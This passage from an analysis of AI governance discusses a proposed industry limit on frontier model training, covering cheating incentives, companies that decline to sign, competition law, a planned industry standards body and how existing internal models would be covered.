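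Knowing what rivals are doing may not be enough, though. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by secretly crossing the limit and lose $30 billion if caught. Cheating would pay unless the chance of detection were above one in three. Altman and Brockman propose no penalty, so a company would risk mainly its reputation. If the loss were only $11 billion, the chance of detection would have to be more than 90 per cent to make cheating unprofitable.

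### Developers who don't sign

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Developers who publish their models' weights may also refuse. President Trump dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

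A limit affects the leading companies first, so outsiders can catch up while the leaders wait. Suppose the companies that sign are eight months ahead of the best outsider. If the signers all reach the limit together and then wait two years for the safety milestone, the outsider could be past the limit for 16 months before the signers can train past it. The lead would probably last longer if the outsider had relied on copying the leaders, and Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. Amodei wants to protect the lead with restrictions on chip exports and better security against theft, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

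So an agreement among a few companies could limit training for months, but a limit that lasts for years needs governments. OpenAI has accepted this in principle. In June, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Their November proposals are more concrete about measurement but less clear about the role of governments.

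Competition law is another reason to involve governments. It generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back better products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Companies can probably share a test or a way of calculating perplexity with little legal risk. An agreement not to train a better model before a certain milestone is riskier, even if made for good reasons. A law requiring the limit would largely remove that risk.

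Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. A perplexity limit would at least leave smaller companies free to train until they reached it. They would have more reason to complain if the leaders set expensive testing rules for everyone, or stopped newcomers at a level the leaders had already passed.

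### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a body through which they could set a common limit to training. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help them test models before release. It might also do its own testing.

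The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body to test the most powerful models before the public could use them. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, but it can fine them or bar them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. Hassabis also wanted the US government to back the new body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had wanted federal oversight before they planned a body of their own.

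Without a government behind it, the new body would have little power over a member that chose to leave. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

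Tests before release would also miss a model that a developer trains but doesn't release. To enforce a training limit, the body would need access during pretraining, its own secret test data and the right to publish violations. The companies could grant all of this by contract, which would be a useful start even if a law came later. The plan as reported so far doesn't include these terms.

### What a limit would change for a withheld model

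A verified limit would remove a developer's best excuse for building a successor, which is that a rival would build the same thing anyway. This would hold at least while the major rivals kept to the agreement and outsiders remained behind. The developer would then have to defend the successor on its merits, such as better behaviour or its value to medicine.

A limit on training would not make existing models any safer. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart includes an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, so an agreement would also have to cover models that passed the limit before it took effect. If developers could keep using those models freely, a company that hurried to finish one before signing would do better than a company that waited.

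Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would deal with part of this by keeping a new model out of research on its successor while people examined it. But as Amodei describes it, the wait restricts what a developer uses the model for and doesn't clearly prevent more RL on the model itself. A developer would also need limits on that RL and on internal use until it had fixed whatever made the model unfit for release.
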